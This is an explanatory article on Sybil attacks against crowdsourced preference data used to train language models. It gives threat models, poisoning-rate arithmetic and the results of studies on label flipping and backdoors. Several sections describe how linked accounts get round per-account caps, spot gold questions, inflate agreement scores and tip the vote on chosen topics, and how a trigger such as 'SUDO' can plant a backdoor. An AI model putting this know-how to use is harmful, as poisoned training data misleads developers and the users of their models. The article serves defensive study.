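# Sybil attacks on crowdsourced human-preference data for language models: threat models and documented evidence

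## Preference data and the Sybil attack

Companies train chat assistants partly on preference data, which consists of human judgements about which of two answers is better. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives two reasons for this method: nobody can write a formula for what people want from an answer, and people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The method assumes that the judgements come from many different people. In a Sybil attack, one operator (a person or a group) acts through many accounts that the system treats as different people.

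### From one label to a trained model

An annotator is an account that supplies labels, paid or unpaid. The annotator reads a prompt, such as a request to explain why the sky is blue, and picks between two answers, A and B, both written by a language model. Some interfaces offer eight steps between "A is much better" and "B is much better", though according to Lambert developers still reduce the choice to a binary signal before training. One comparison consists of the prompt, the two answers, and a label for the preferred one.

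The meaning of "better" depends on the instructions, which can be loose. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful answer in one task and the more harmful answer in another, where the aim was to provoke bad behaviour. They mostly let the workers decide what counted as helpful or harmful. The preferred answer may also be incorrect, because when both answers are wrong the label marks the less bad one. So for most comparisons, developers have no answer key to check the labels against.

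The developer next trains a reward model, a model that scores answers as annotators would. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. To get from scores to preferences, developers use the Bradley-Terry formula, in which s(A) and s(B) are the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives a probability of about 73% that an annotator prefers A. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, since only the difference counts.

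Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible under this formula. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the actual label. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 for a label of A and 1.31 for a label of B. The gradient of the penalty with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of one minus the label's probability, which is 0.27 for A, the expected label, and 0.73 for B. A label that contradicts the current scores therefore has a larger effect on them than a label that agrees, whether it comes from a thoughtful dissenter, a careless worker or an attacker.

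The standard formula for training a reward model has no term for who supplied the label. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) write each training record as a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, and the reward model receives nothing else. A developer may well keep account names in a separate log, and may use them to drop or down-weight some labels before training. Without such a step, a thousand comparisons from one operator carry the same weight as one comparison from each of a thousand people.

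The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in the narrower sense. The language model writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them without any human judgement, and a learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score highly. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, because the reward model's scores are reliable only for answers resembling those it was trained on. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained OpenAI's InstructGPT models this way. They trained the reward model on labelled answers to about 33,000 prompts, then ran the reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

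Whatever the reward model learned from the annotators, right or wrong, therefore becomes the standard for judging answers that no annotator saw. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers. The procedure can also change a model a great deal. Their labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, although some of that gain comes from example answers that the labellers wrote for an earlier stage of training.

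*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of that name (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, making preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but an answer's score now depends on how much more probable the trained model makes it than a fixed reference model does.

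### Why a system cannot count people by counting accounts

The term "Sybil attack" comes from research on computer networks. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur used it to mean one participant forging multiple identities. Brian Zill, a colleague at Microsoft Research, had suggested the name, which comes from a book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder.

Douceur was writing about peer-to-peer systems, in which computers owned by strangers do work for one another. Such a system might store a file on several strangers' computers so that no single dishonest stranger can destroy it, but this precaution fails if those computers are really one machine using several names. Douceur therefore distinguishes the entity, which is the actual participant, from the identity, which is all that other participants can observe. On a labelling platform, the entity is a person and the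 identity is an account.

To make sure that two identities belong to two different entities, a system can rely on a trusted authority to vouch for each one. Without such an authority, it can test newcomers itself or rely on members it has already accepted to vouch for them. Douceur shows that both substitutes fail.

Testing means giving each participant a task that one entity could not complete twice in the time allowed, such as solving a computational puzzle. But an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten participants. If the tests take place at different times, the attacker can pass as any number of participants by reusing the same resources. Douceur's proofs concern computers, but the same reasoning applies to people. If a screening test for annotators lasts an hour and applicants can take it whenever they like, one person can pass it eight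 times in a working day under eight names. Even if the test measures skill well, its results can't be used to tell how many people passed.

Having members vouch for newcomers works no better. If a network admits anyone whom two members recommend, two dishonest members can recommend an unlimited number of invented identities. If honest members don't coordinate when they check newcomers, even a lone attacker with minimal resources can show a different identity to each separate pair of members, and so get 50 identities accepted in a network with 100 honest members.

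To avoid these results without an authority, a system would need participants with nearly identical resources and would have to check all identities at the same moment. If it relied on vouching, it would also need more participants to vouch for each identity than there are dishonest participants. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for any large system, and they seem unrealistic for a platform whose annotators log in from different countries at different hours.

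Unlike a peer-to-peer network, a labelling platform is run by a company that can act as the authority. Douceur's result therefore does not make Sybil attacks on preference data inevitable, but the protection is only as good as the company's check that each account belongs to a different person. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method for that check. In practice, somebody has to do it by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive at scale. The authority must also find and revoke lost or stolen identities.

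Many systems settle for a simpler check, such as counting network addresses. Douceur argues that this also relies on an authority, though implicitly, because the system trusts whoever issues the addresses to issue them sparingly. He warns that a change to the address system, made for unrelated reasons, can remove the protection even if the platform changes nothing.

### A vote among five people

Suppose five people, each with one account, judge the same two answers. A set of annotators who label the same comparison is called a panel, and here the panel's majority decides the label. Four people prefer A and one prefers B, so the label is A. The person who prefers B then opens four more accounts and votes for B with each of them. B now wins five to four, although nobody has changed their mind and each account has voted only once.

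Counting one vote per account is a fair substitute for counting one vote per person only while each person has one account. Otherwise, an operator can outvote even unanimous honest voters by controlling one more account than they have. Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023), in *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, name majority voting as a typical target for this reason. The same arithmetic applies in their setting, where many computers jointly train a model without a central server and the fake participants are computers rather than annotators.

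Dropping the majority rule and passing every vote to the reward model as its own comparison would not restore the honest result. With four votes to one, the Bradley-Terry formula fits best when A's score exceeds B's by the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, which corresponds to an 80% chance that an annotator prefers A. With four votes to five, the best-fitting difference is about −0.22 and the chance falls to 44%. (A real reward model learns from thousands of different prompts at once, so no single pair of answers fixes its scores this neatly.)

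Preference datasets often use only one annotator per comparison, so an operator with extra accounts has nobody to outvote. Rando and Tramèr note that in the Anthropic data from Bai and colleagues, a single annotator chose each prompt and ranked the two answers. In such a dataset, extra accounts let one operator supply more of the comparisons than a per-account limit would allow, while the work appears to come from unconnected people.

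### Where judgements come from, and what an operator wants

How hard it is to open a second account depends on the collection channel, the route by which judgements arrive. There are five:

- Vetted contractors: a developer or its supplier selects and pays a known workforce, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT with a screening test.
- An open crowdsourcing platform: people register and take on small paid tasks, an arrangement that Amazon's Mechanical Turk made familiar.
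- Volunteers: people label for free, usually because they support the project.
- Public voting: visitors to a site such as Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one or declare a tie.
- Feedback buttons in a product: users click thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, or choose between two that the product shows them.

Some developers use clicks from the last two channels only to evaluate their models, not to train them, and outsiders can seldom tell which developers do this. A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so it becomes part of a comparison only if the developer pairs that answer with another.

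Some comparisons are labeled by a language model instead of a human annotator because it is much cheaper. Lambert puts the cost of one human preference label at roughly $1 or more in 2026, sometimes above $10, and that of an AI label at less than a cent. He also reports that leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that the mix of human and AI labels behind the latest models is not public. Assessing a particular dataset's exposure to Sybil attacks therefore starts with finding out how much of it came from people, and through which channel.

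An operator may want money, influence over a model, or both. Extra accounts bring in more paid tasks regardless of which answers win, as long as the platform accepts the work, so only an operator who wants influence needs to favor particular answers. Discovering forty accounts under one operator gives a platform good evidence that someone broke its rules, but it would have to examine the labels to learn whether that person was also trying to steer a model.

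## Setting out the threat: who attacks, through which channel, with how many accounts

A threat model for a preference dataset describes what an operator might want from the data, what an account lets its holder do, how many accounts the operator would need, and what the operator gains by having several. These depend on how the developer collected the data, so each dataset needs its own threat model. The example below uses an imaginary dataset of 40,000 comparisons with one label each, in which no account may supply more than 100 labels.

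### Step 1: name the aim

When attackers want money, the payment scheme affects how tempting extra accounts are. Bai and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers by the task and workers from Upwork, a freelancing site, by the hour, and they note that paying by the task encouraged quicker conversations. It would also reward careless clicking on several accounts. Hourly pay can be exploited too, since one person can bill the same hour under two names.

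Other operators want to influence the model. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, imagine marketing teams that want a model to praise their products or criticise a competitor's. Their six experimental targets included Coca-Cola and Pfizer, but also refugees and Planned Parenthood, because the same technique could shift what a model says on a political topic. The maker of a language model may also want a higher place on a public leaderboard, in which case the votes are useful to it even if nobody trains on them.

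An attacker may have the more specialised aim of planting a backdoor, which is behaviour that a poisoned model shows only when a chosen word or phrase is present. The attacker in Rando and Tramèr's experiments wants harmful answers to any prompt that contains the word "SUDO", and safe answers to all others so that nobody notices. An operator may instead want to make the model worse in general. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* that most earlier research on reversed labels assumed this aim, whereas their own attacker wants to promote or demote chosen answers.

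The threat model should also state how the operator would measure success. When the goal is a favourable mention of a target, Baumgärtner and colleagues give the trained model new prompts and count the answers that mention the target in the desired tone. For a backdoor, the operator needs to measure the model's behaviour both with and without the trigger.

### Step 2: list the powers of one account

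The attackers in published studies have different powers, and an attack that works with one set of powers may be impossible with another. Wu and colleagues' attacker, the least powerful, can reverse a limited number of labels but can't change the answers, which the developer usually fixes in advance. Rando and Tramèr's attacker also writes prompts. Baumgärtner and colleagues' attacker, the most powerful, adds whole comparisons, including answers that Google's PaLM 2 model wrote to resemble the original preferred answer while praising or criticising the target.

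On an ordinary labelling page, the developer's model writes both answers, so annotators can't supply their own. But late in their project, Bai and colleagues let the Upwork workers edit one of the two answers, and stored the edited version as preferred to the original. This affected less than 10% of the comparisons from that phase. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes an open project in which volunteers both wrote and ranked the assistant's replies. An operator there could use one account to write a reply that praises a product, and other accounts to rank it first.

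A backdoor is easier to plant when the same person writes the prompt and picks the answer. In Bai and colleagues' interface, a worker typed a message, read two answers, chose one, and continued the conversation. A worker could therefore put a trigger in the message and then choose the harmful answer. InstructGPT's prompts, by contrast, came mainly from OpenAI's customers, while hired contractors labelled the answers.

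Rando and Tramèr suggest making the data more robust by having different people write the prompts and label the answers. Suppose an operator supplies 5% of the prompts and 5% of the labels, and the developer assigns the labelling at random. The operator then labels its own prompts in 5% × 5% = 0.25% of the comparisons, or 100 out of 40,000. If annotators label their own prompts, the operator controls both the prompt and the label in 5% of the comparisons, or 2,000. Separating the roles would have been awkward for Bai and colleagues, though, because what a worker wrote next depended on the answer they had just chosen.

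An attacker's power also depends on whether they can choose their tasks. Suppose that 400 of the 40,000 comparisons concern vaccines. An annotator who receives 100 random tasks will see about one of them, but an annotator who can pick tasks by topic could label 100, a quarter of the dataset's vaccine comparisons. Annotators who write their own prompts have similar freedom. OpenAssistant's volunteers could choose the type of task, such as writing or ranking, or take one at random. Choosing the type gives an attacker less power than choosing the topic.

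Finally, the operator may know how the developer checks quality. A common check is the gold question, a task with a known answer that the developer mixes in with the rest. *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's paper on a model that answers questions with the help of a web browser, describes a similar check in which the researchers labelled around 100 comparisons themselves and had every annotator label the same ones. Linked accounts make such a check easier to spot, because if most tasks go to only one annotator, a task that turns up on two of the operator's accounts is probably a test. The operator can then answer it carefully and label the rest as they like.

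Bai and colleagues found gold questions hard to use because every worker held a different conversation with models that kept changing. They also tried having workers rate one another's conversations, but workers who raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. So they judged workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their writing was. An operator who knew this could write good messages and still choose whichever answers they wanted.

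Wu and colleagues distinguish attackers who know the entire dataset from attackers who know and can alter only part of it. An attacker who operates annotator accounts is normally the second, weaker kind, because each account gives access only to its own tasks.

### Step 3: work out the poisoning rate

The poisoning rate is the share of the comparisons in a dataset that the attacker supplied or altered. With one label per comparison, it is:

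poisoning rate = accounts × labels per account ÷ all labels

In the example, one account that uses its full allowance reaches 100 ÷ 40,000 = 0.25%. Twenty accounts reach 2,000 ÷ 40,000 = 5%, which is about the rate at which Rando and Tramèr's backdoor survived the whole training process. Other aims may need a larger or smaller share. To reach 1%, the operator needs 1% × 40,000 ÷ 100 = 4 accounts.

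This formula gives the wrong result if tasks are counted as comparisons, because one task can produce several comparisons. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so 100 tasks could yield 3,600 comparisons from a single account, or 9% of the example dataset. Ouyang and colleagues divide the training penalty for each ranking by its number of pairs, which reduces its weight to roughly that of one comparison. If a developer simply pooled the pairs, the account would keep its 9%. A conversation in Bai and colleagues' data typically contained about four comparisons, so a cap of 100 conversations would allow about 400 comparisons.

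The poisoning rate also depends on which comparisons are counted in the total. Bai and colleagues collected about 162,000 comparisons, but only about 44,000 came from the task of provoking harmful behaviour. Two thousand poisoned comparisons would make up 1.2% of the whole dataset but 4.5% of that part. For an operator who wants a model to help with crimes, the higher figure is probably more relevant, because honest labels on recipes and cover letters do little to counteract the poisoned ones. Published rates also use different totals. Baumgärtner and colleagues state theirs relative to the original dataset, before adding the poisoned comparisons.

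The number of accounts also depends on how the operator gets them. Wu and colleagues mention registering on Mechanical Turk or Prolific, a site that recruits people for studies, and getting hired through an outsourcing company. They also mention paying existing annotators to submit chosen labels and infecting users' devices with malware. A bribed annotator is a real, separate person, so bribery is not a Sybil attack and identity checks won't stop it. The same formula applies, but the budget for bribes, rather than the supply of false identities, limits the number of accounts.

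### Step 4: ask what the extra accounts buy

The first use of extra accounts in the example is to get round the cap. OpenAI applied a cap of this type to the InstructGPT prompts, accepting at most 200 per user ID. It also split the training, validation and test sets by user ID, so that the test prompts would come from customers whose data the model had not trained on. A customer with many IDs could have got round both measures. Their prompts would have appeared in both the training and test sets, and a model could then have done well on the test partly because it had trained on prompts from the same person.

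Extra accounts also let an operator fill the panel of annotators who label the same comparison. InstructGPT's developers had only one contractor label each comparison in most cases, to save money, but some later datasets use several annotators. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, in which each of 10,461 comparisons has two labels from experts and two from ordinary crowdworkers, and *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports three to five annotators per comparison in HelpSteer2.

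Suppose the developer of the 40,000 comparisons buys three labels for each and lets the majority decide. There are now 120,000 labels, and the operator's twenty accounts can still supply 2,000. If annotators can choose their tasks, the operator needs two accounts to win each vote, so the 2,000 labels decide 1,000 comparisons, or 2.5% of the dataset instead of 5%. If the developer assigns tasks at random, the operator holds one label in 60. The chance that at least two of the three labels on a comparison belong to the operator is then:

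3 × (1/60)² × (59/60) + (1/60)³ ≈ 0.08%

This comes to about 33 comparisons. A panel therefore protects the data far better when annotators can't choose what they label.

The figure of 33 excludes comparisons where the operator has one label and the two honest annotators disagree. InstructGPT's contractors agreed about 73% of the time. At that rate, honest annotators would split on 27% of comparisons, and the operator would cast the deciding vote on about 520. An honest third annotator would have voted the same way as the operator in roughly half of those, so the operator changes the result in about 260. A panel therefore gives less protection on close questions than on clear ones, even with random assignment.

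Where developers reward agreement between annotators, linked accounts can raise their scores by agreeing with each other. OpenAI monitored agreement for WebGPT, where annotators agreed with one another 73% of the time. An account that agreed with honest annotators on only 60% of shared tasks would fall below that rate. But if a third of the labels it is compared with come from linked accounts that always vote as it does, its average rises to (1/3 × 100%) + (2/3 × 60%), or about 73%. Linked accounts can't raise their agreement with the researchers' own labels this way, and OpenAI measured that too.

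OpenAssistant did not pay its volunteers, but they competed for points, and a reply earned more if other users ranked it highly. Users could also act against each other. According to Kilcher and colleagues, moderators had a "Trollboard" that ranked users by the reports, down-votes and negative labels they had received. Under the project's published settings, the software deleted any reply with more than four red flags, so someone with five accounts could have removed a stranger's reply as well as promoting their own.

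Having several accounts also helps an operator keep submitting labels after one account is banned. Bai and colleagues banned a small number of Mechanical Turk workers for very poor data. If the developer in the example bans one of the twenty accounts and deletes its labels, but doesn't connect it to the other nineteen, the operator's share falls only from 5% to about 4.8%.

Using many accounts may also hide how much of the data comes from one source. Bai and colleagues evaluated only their most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who together had supplied about 80% of the data. An operator who supplied 5% of the data from one account would have been in this group, whose members averaged 4%. The same operator using twenty accounts, each supplying 0.25%, would probably have escaped review.

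### The five channels compared

A developer can make eligible accounts on an open platform harder to get. Bai and colleagues admitted only Mechanical Turk workers who were based in the United States and had the "Masters" qualification, which Amazon grants to workers with a good record, so registering a new account was not enough to take part.

Votes can become training data even when the voters don't intend it. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which Baumgärtner and colleagues used in their experiments, derives about 349,000 training comparisons from up-votes and down-votes on Reddit. In the table below, the entries for public voting and feedback buttons describe common arrangements, but individual sites differ.

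| Channel | Cost of another account | Cap per account | Checks | Labels per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted contractors | High: a screening test or paid trial under another name | Often none, so one person may do a large share | Agreement with researchers, manual review, regular contact | Usually one |
| Open crowdsourcing platform | Low to moderate: registration, plus any location or work record the developer demands | The developer's choice | Spot-checks, gold questions, bans | One in Anthropic's 2022 data, more in some later datasets |
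| Volunteers | Low: usually a free registration | In OpenAssistant, eight unfinished tasks within five minutes, with no total in the published settings | Flags from other users, review by moderators | Three rankings in OpenAssistant |
| Public voting | Low, or nothing where the site accepts anonymous votes | Often one vote per item | The site's own measures against abuse | From one to thousands, depending on the site |
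| Feedback buttons | From nothing to the price of a subscription | The developer's choice | Seldom public | Usually one, from the person who wrote the prompt |

The InstructGPT limit of 200 prompts per user ID is the closest published parallel to a cap on feedback-button clicks, although it applied to prompts rather than clicks. An ID was also harder to get than it would be today, because OpenAI admitted users from a waiting list for most of that project.

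### Few annotators or many

Preference datasets often depend on very few people. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They kept the team small so that researchers could stay in close contact with people who did the work full time. Bai and colleagues later settled on around 30 regular workers, about half from Upwork and half from Mechanical Turk. The Mechanical Turk workers supplied 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a typical week, because they took on more work and finished conversations faster.

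OpenAI hired 10 contractors from Upwork and 46 through the labelling company Surge AI for WebGPT, yet five people produced around half of the data, which included example answers as well as comparisons. OpenAssistant had over 13,500 volunteers, but Kilcher and colleagues report that a small number of "power users" contributed a significant proportion of the dataset, and they warn that these users' values are probably over-represented.

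The next table shows how many places in each workforce an operator would need to fill to supply 5% of the data. The figures for InstructGPT, MultiPref and OpenAssistant assume that the work is divided evenly. The figures for the other two are based on the average share of the most prolific people.

| Dataset | Annotators | Share per person | Places needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 56 | About 10% for each of the top five | 1 |
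| Anthropic, 2022 | Varied; about 20 did most of the early work | About 4% for each of those 20 | 2 |
| InstructGPT | About 40 | 2.5% | 2 |
| MultiPref | 227 | 0.44% | 12 |
| OpenAssistant | Over 13,500 | Less than 0.01% | About 675, or far fewer with the output of a power user |

An operator who was one of WebGPT's leading contractors would not have needed a second account, but that position would have been hard to get. *WebGPT* describes a paid trial lasting a few hours, after which the researchers checked each candidate's work by hand. Contractors were generally highly educated, and they took about 10 minutes on average per comparison because they had to check claims against references. At that pace, one person would need more than 300 hours to complete 2,000 comparisons, though an operator who skipped the reading would need much less time.

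A small vetted group is therefore harder to enter, but each member supplies a larger share of the data. To supply 5% of the data, an operator needs two average places in a team of 40, or twenty accounts on an open platform with the cap in the example. The small team is the harder target only if getting one place in it takes more than ten times the resources of getting one open account. That seems likely where contractors must pass a test and speak to the researchers every week, and less likely where an agency supplies names that the developer never checks.

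A cap on labels per account limits each account's influence but forces the developer to recruit more people. With a cap of 100 labels, 40,000 comparisons require at least 400 annotators, ten times as many as OpenAI hired for InstructGPT. Researchers can get to know 40 contractors through a shared chat room, as Ouyang and colleagues did. With 400, they would have to rely much more on the platform's assurance that each account belongs to a different person.

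## How coordinated labels differ from ordinary labeller error

Honest annotators often disagree, and some of that disagreement reflects taste rather than mistakes. Here, a label is wrong if it differs from the one that most honest annotators would give after reading both answers carefully. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time. Annotators would agree at this rate if each independently gave the wrong label in 16% of comparisons (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73).

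An operator with linked accounts may supply no more wrong labels than tired workers do. The two differ in how their errors are correlated, and a developer who measures only the error rate will miss that difference.

### Independent mistakes, shared causes and plans

Errors are independent when one annotator's mistake doesn't make the next annotator more or less likely to make one. For example, one annotator might misread a prompt and another might click the wrong button. If several such annotators label the same comparison, their mistakes tend to cancel out.

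Annotators can also make the same mistake because something misled all of them. If the instructions ask for detailed answers, many people may choose the longer answer even when the extra length is padding. Nobody planned this, but hiring more annotators won't fix it because they will read the same instructions.

A chatbot can have the same effect if many annotators ask it what to choose. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts, and analysed 46 summaries from 44 workers. They trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from human ones, and checked its results against records of what the workers had typed and pasted. They estimate that 33–46% of the summaries came from workers who used a language model. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at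 20–45% for the lower estimate and 31–61% for the higher one.

These figures date from June 2023 and concern writing, which takes more effort than clicking on one of two answers, so they don't show what share of preference labels come from chatbots. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put the rate of language model use at about 30% on a summarisation task. Asking workers not to use language models and making it harder, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut that rate by about half. The follow-up also found that the machine-assisted summaries were good but resembled one another, which is a problem for a panel of annotators.

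Labels are coordinated when one operator decides what several accounts will choose. Misleading instructions can also lead several labellers to make the same error, but an operator can pick which comparisons to corrupt, label the rest honestly, and change tactics when the developer adds a check.

### The same error rate on a panel of five

Suppose five annotators label each comparison, the majority decides, and each honest annotator is wrong 25% of the time. The table shows how often the majority is wrong under different arrangements.

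| Who sits on the panel | Majority wrong |
|---|---|
| Five independent annotators | 10.4% |
| Two independent annotators and three who copy one chatbot that is wrong 15% of the time | 15% |
| Three independent annotators and two linked accounts that vote wrongly | 57.8% |
| Two independent annotators and three linked accounts that vote wrongly | 100% |
| Five accounts drawn at random from a large pool in which 20% are linked and always vote wrongly | 31.7% |
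| Five independent annotators who are each wrong 40% of the time | 31.7% |

With five independent annotators, the majority is wrong only if at least three err on the same comparison. The three who copy the chatbot are individually more accurate than the people they replace, but the panel does worse because those three always vote the same way, and the other two can't outvote them when the chatbot is wrong.

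An operator who controls two of the five annotators wins the majority vote if at least one of the three honest annotators mislabels the item. If each honest annotator is independently correct 75% of the time, the chance of that is 1 − 0.75³, or 57.8%. An operator who controls three annotators has a majority however the other two vote.

If the developer fills the panel's seats at random from a large pool, each seat has a 20% chance of going to a linked account, which is always wrong, and an 80% chance of going to an honest annotator, who is wrong 25% of the time. The chance of a wrong vote from any seat is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40%. The last two rows are identical because an operator who votes wrongly on everything, but can't choose where the accounts are placed, does the same damage to the panel's accuracy as unconnected, careless annotators who are each wrong 40% of the time.

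Few operators would want their accounts to mislabel every comparison. Coordination becomes useful when the operator can concentrate accounts on chosen comparisons, or when the wrong labels all favour the same thing across many comparisons, such as answers that praise one company.

### Random flips shrink a preference, targeted labels reverse it

The effect of random error on a whole dataset follows from a short formula. Let q be the share of honest labels that favour answer A, and let p be the chance that a label gets flipped by accident. The share favouring A then becomes:

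new share = (1 − p) × q + p × (1 − q)

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a formula for random label flips. If A's share of the labels is q and each label is flipped with probability p, the flips multiply A's average lead over B by 1 − 2p, from 2q − 1 to (1 − 2p)(2q − 1).

If 75% of honest labels favour A, A leads by 50 percentage points. Flipping 20% of the labels at random cuts the lead to 30 points, and flipping 40% cuts it to 10. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry score difference also shrinks, from 1.10 to 0.62 and then 0.20. Both stay positive as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped.

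A developer can make up for random flips by collecting more data. If a fraction p of labels are flipped, detecting a small lead takes roughly 1 / (1 − 2p)² times as many labels, which is about 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%. A developer who knows the flip rate can also correct for it during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO that subtracts the expected contribution of flipped labels and divides the result by 1 − 2p. The correction fails at a flip rate of 50%, where the labels carry no information and the divisor is zero.

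Targeted labels can reverse the majority on one topic while making up a small share of the dataset. Suppose that 400 of the 40,000 comparisons in the earlier example concern vaccines, and that each pairs an answer recommending vaccination with one that casts doubt on it. Honest annotators choose the recommendation 75% of the time, so the count is 300 to 100. If an operator supplies 134 of the 400 labels and always chooses doubt, the remaining 266 honest labels split 199.5 to 66.5 on average, and the operator's labels raise the total for doubt to 200.5. The majority now favours doubt, although the operator supplied only 0.335% of the dataset.

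If the same number of flips, 134, fell at random across all 40,000 comparisons, about one would land on a vaccine question. Even if all 134 fell at random within the vaccine questions, the recommendation would still lead by 58% to 42%.

With the cap of 100 labels per account, the operator needs two accounts if annotators can choose their tasks, but if the developer assigns tasks at random, the operator needs about 134, a third of a workforce of 400. Random assignment makes each account harder to spot, however, because only one of its 100 labels has to be corrupt. The operator can label the other 99 comparisons honestly, and one corrupt label will not stand out among people who are wrong a quarter of the time.

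The operator needs the fewest labels to change the majority on contentious questions. If honest annotators favour one side by only 55% to 45%, the operator needs 37 labels out of 400 instead of 134. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that real preference data contains more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. The dataset's average error rate is therefore a poor guide to how many labels it would take to change the majority on a particular topic.

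Changing the majority label on a topic does not guarantee a change in the trained model, and only experiments can show what share of poisoned labels is enough to cause one.

### What studies of random noise have measured

Estimates of noise in real datasets vary widely. Wang and colleagues cite a usual range of 20–40%, whereas *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 5–20% as a range that covers most cases. Part of the gap may come from whether researchers count differences of opinion as errors.

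Wang and colleagues randomly flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels in two public datasets. To test a reward model, they generated 20 answers to each prompt with a language model, selected the one the reward model rated highest, and used GPT-5 to compare it with the language model's default answer. A win rate of 50% means the selected answers were no better than the defaults.

With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and Anthropic's dialogue data, the win rate was 80.0% without added label flips, 78.3% with 20% and 69.7% with 40%. A smaller Qwen model's win rate fell more, from 63.4% to 55.5% and then 43.9%. On the Llama dialogue task, DPO's win rate also fell more than the reward model's, from 85.4% to 80.4% and then 69.8%. The datasets already contained some noise, so the figures without added flips do not describe clean data.

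Their own method changes the training penalty so that labels which strongly contradict the model's current scores have little influence. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, it raised the Llama reward model's win rate from 69.1% to 77.5% when 40% of labels were flipped. This helps against mistakes that contradict a pattern in the rest of the data. But if an operator's labels form the pattern on a topic, the honest labels on that topic look mistaken.

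*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar gradual decline in reward models trained with some labels replaced by random ones. Accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of comparisons with known answers, was 80.4% with 25% random labels, 75.7% with 50%, and 72.2% with 75%. It fell to 53.2%, close to chance, only when every label was random. Because a random choice between two options is right half the time, 50% random labels amount to about 25% flipped labels. Accuracy fell more on difficult chat questions than on safety questions, to 54.8% and 74.3% respectively with 75% random labels.

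The most useful study for judging coordinated labels compared errors with and without a shared direction. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's data after flipping labels either at random or selectively to favour shorter answers. They then measured how often the trained model ranked the preferred answer above the other in test comparisons. The table gives their results for DPO and for Dr. DPO, a variant that other researchers designed to tolerate noisy labels.

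| Labels flipped | DPO, random | DPO, favouring short answers | Dr. DPO, random | Dr. DPO, favouring short answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 62.7% | 48.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% |

Flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered DPO's accuracy by one percentage point, while flipping 10% in favour of short answers lowered it by more than 11, to barely above chance. Dr. DPO handled random flips well at every rate up to 30%, but flips in a shared direction pushed its accuracy below 50% at rates of 20% and above. DPO's accuracy rises between 10% and 20% in the table's third column, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the two kinds of flip is large at most rates.

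The experiment shows that flips in a shared direction can do much more harm than the same number of random errors. Nobody coordinated these flips, however, and length is an unusually easy pattern for a model to learn, so the result doesn't show how much an operator promoting a product or an opinion would achieve. Choosing which labels to flip more carefully can strengthen the effect. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) flipped 5% of labels to encourage long answers, and their chosen flips had a stronger effect than flips picked at random from those that also favoured the longer answer.

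In their own method, Cho and colleagues track each comparison during training and reduce its weight if its score difference collapses when they nudge the model slightly. In a test with 20% of labels randomly flipped, 30.1% of the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth of comparisons were flipped. If a developer deleted that fifth, about 70% of the discarded comparisons would be clean.

### Why agreement can make linked accounts look reliable

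When several annotators label each comparison, a developer can do better than a simple majority by giving more weight to reliable people. The usual method dates from a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene. It needs no answer key, because it infers each annotator's reliability from how well their labels fit with everyone else's:

1. Take the majority vote on each comparison as a provisional label.
2. Estimate each annotator's accuracy r from how often they match the provisional labels.
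3. Vote again, giving each annotator a weight of ln(r / (1 − r)).
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the labels stop changing.

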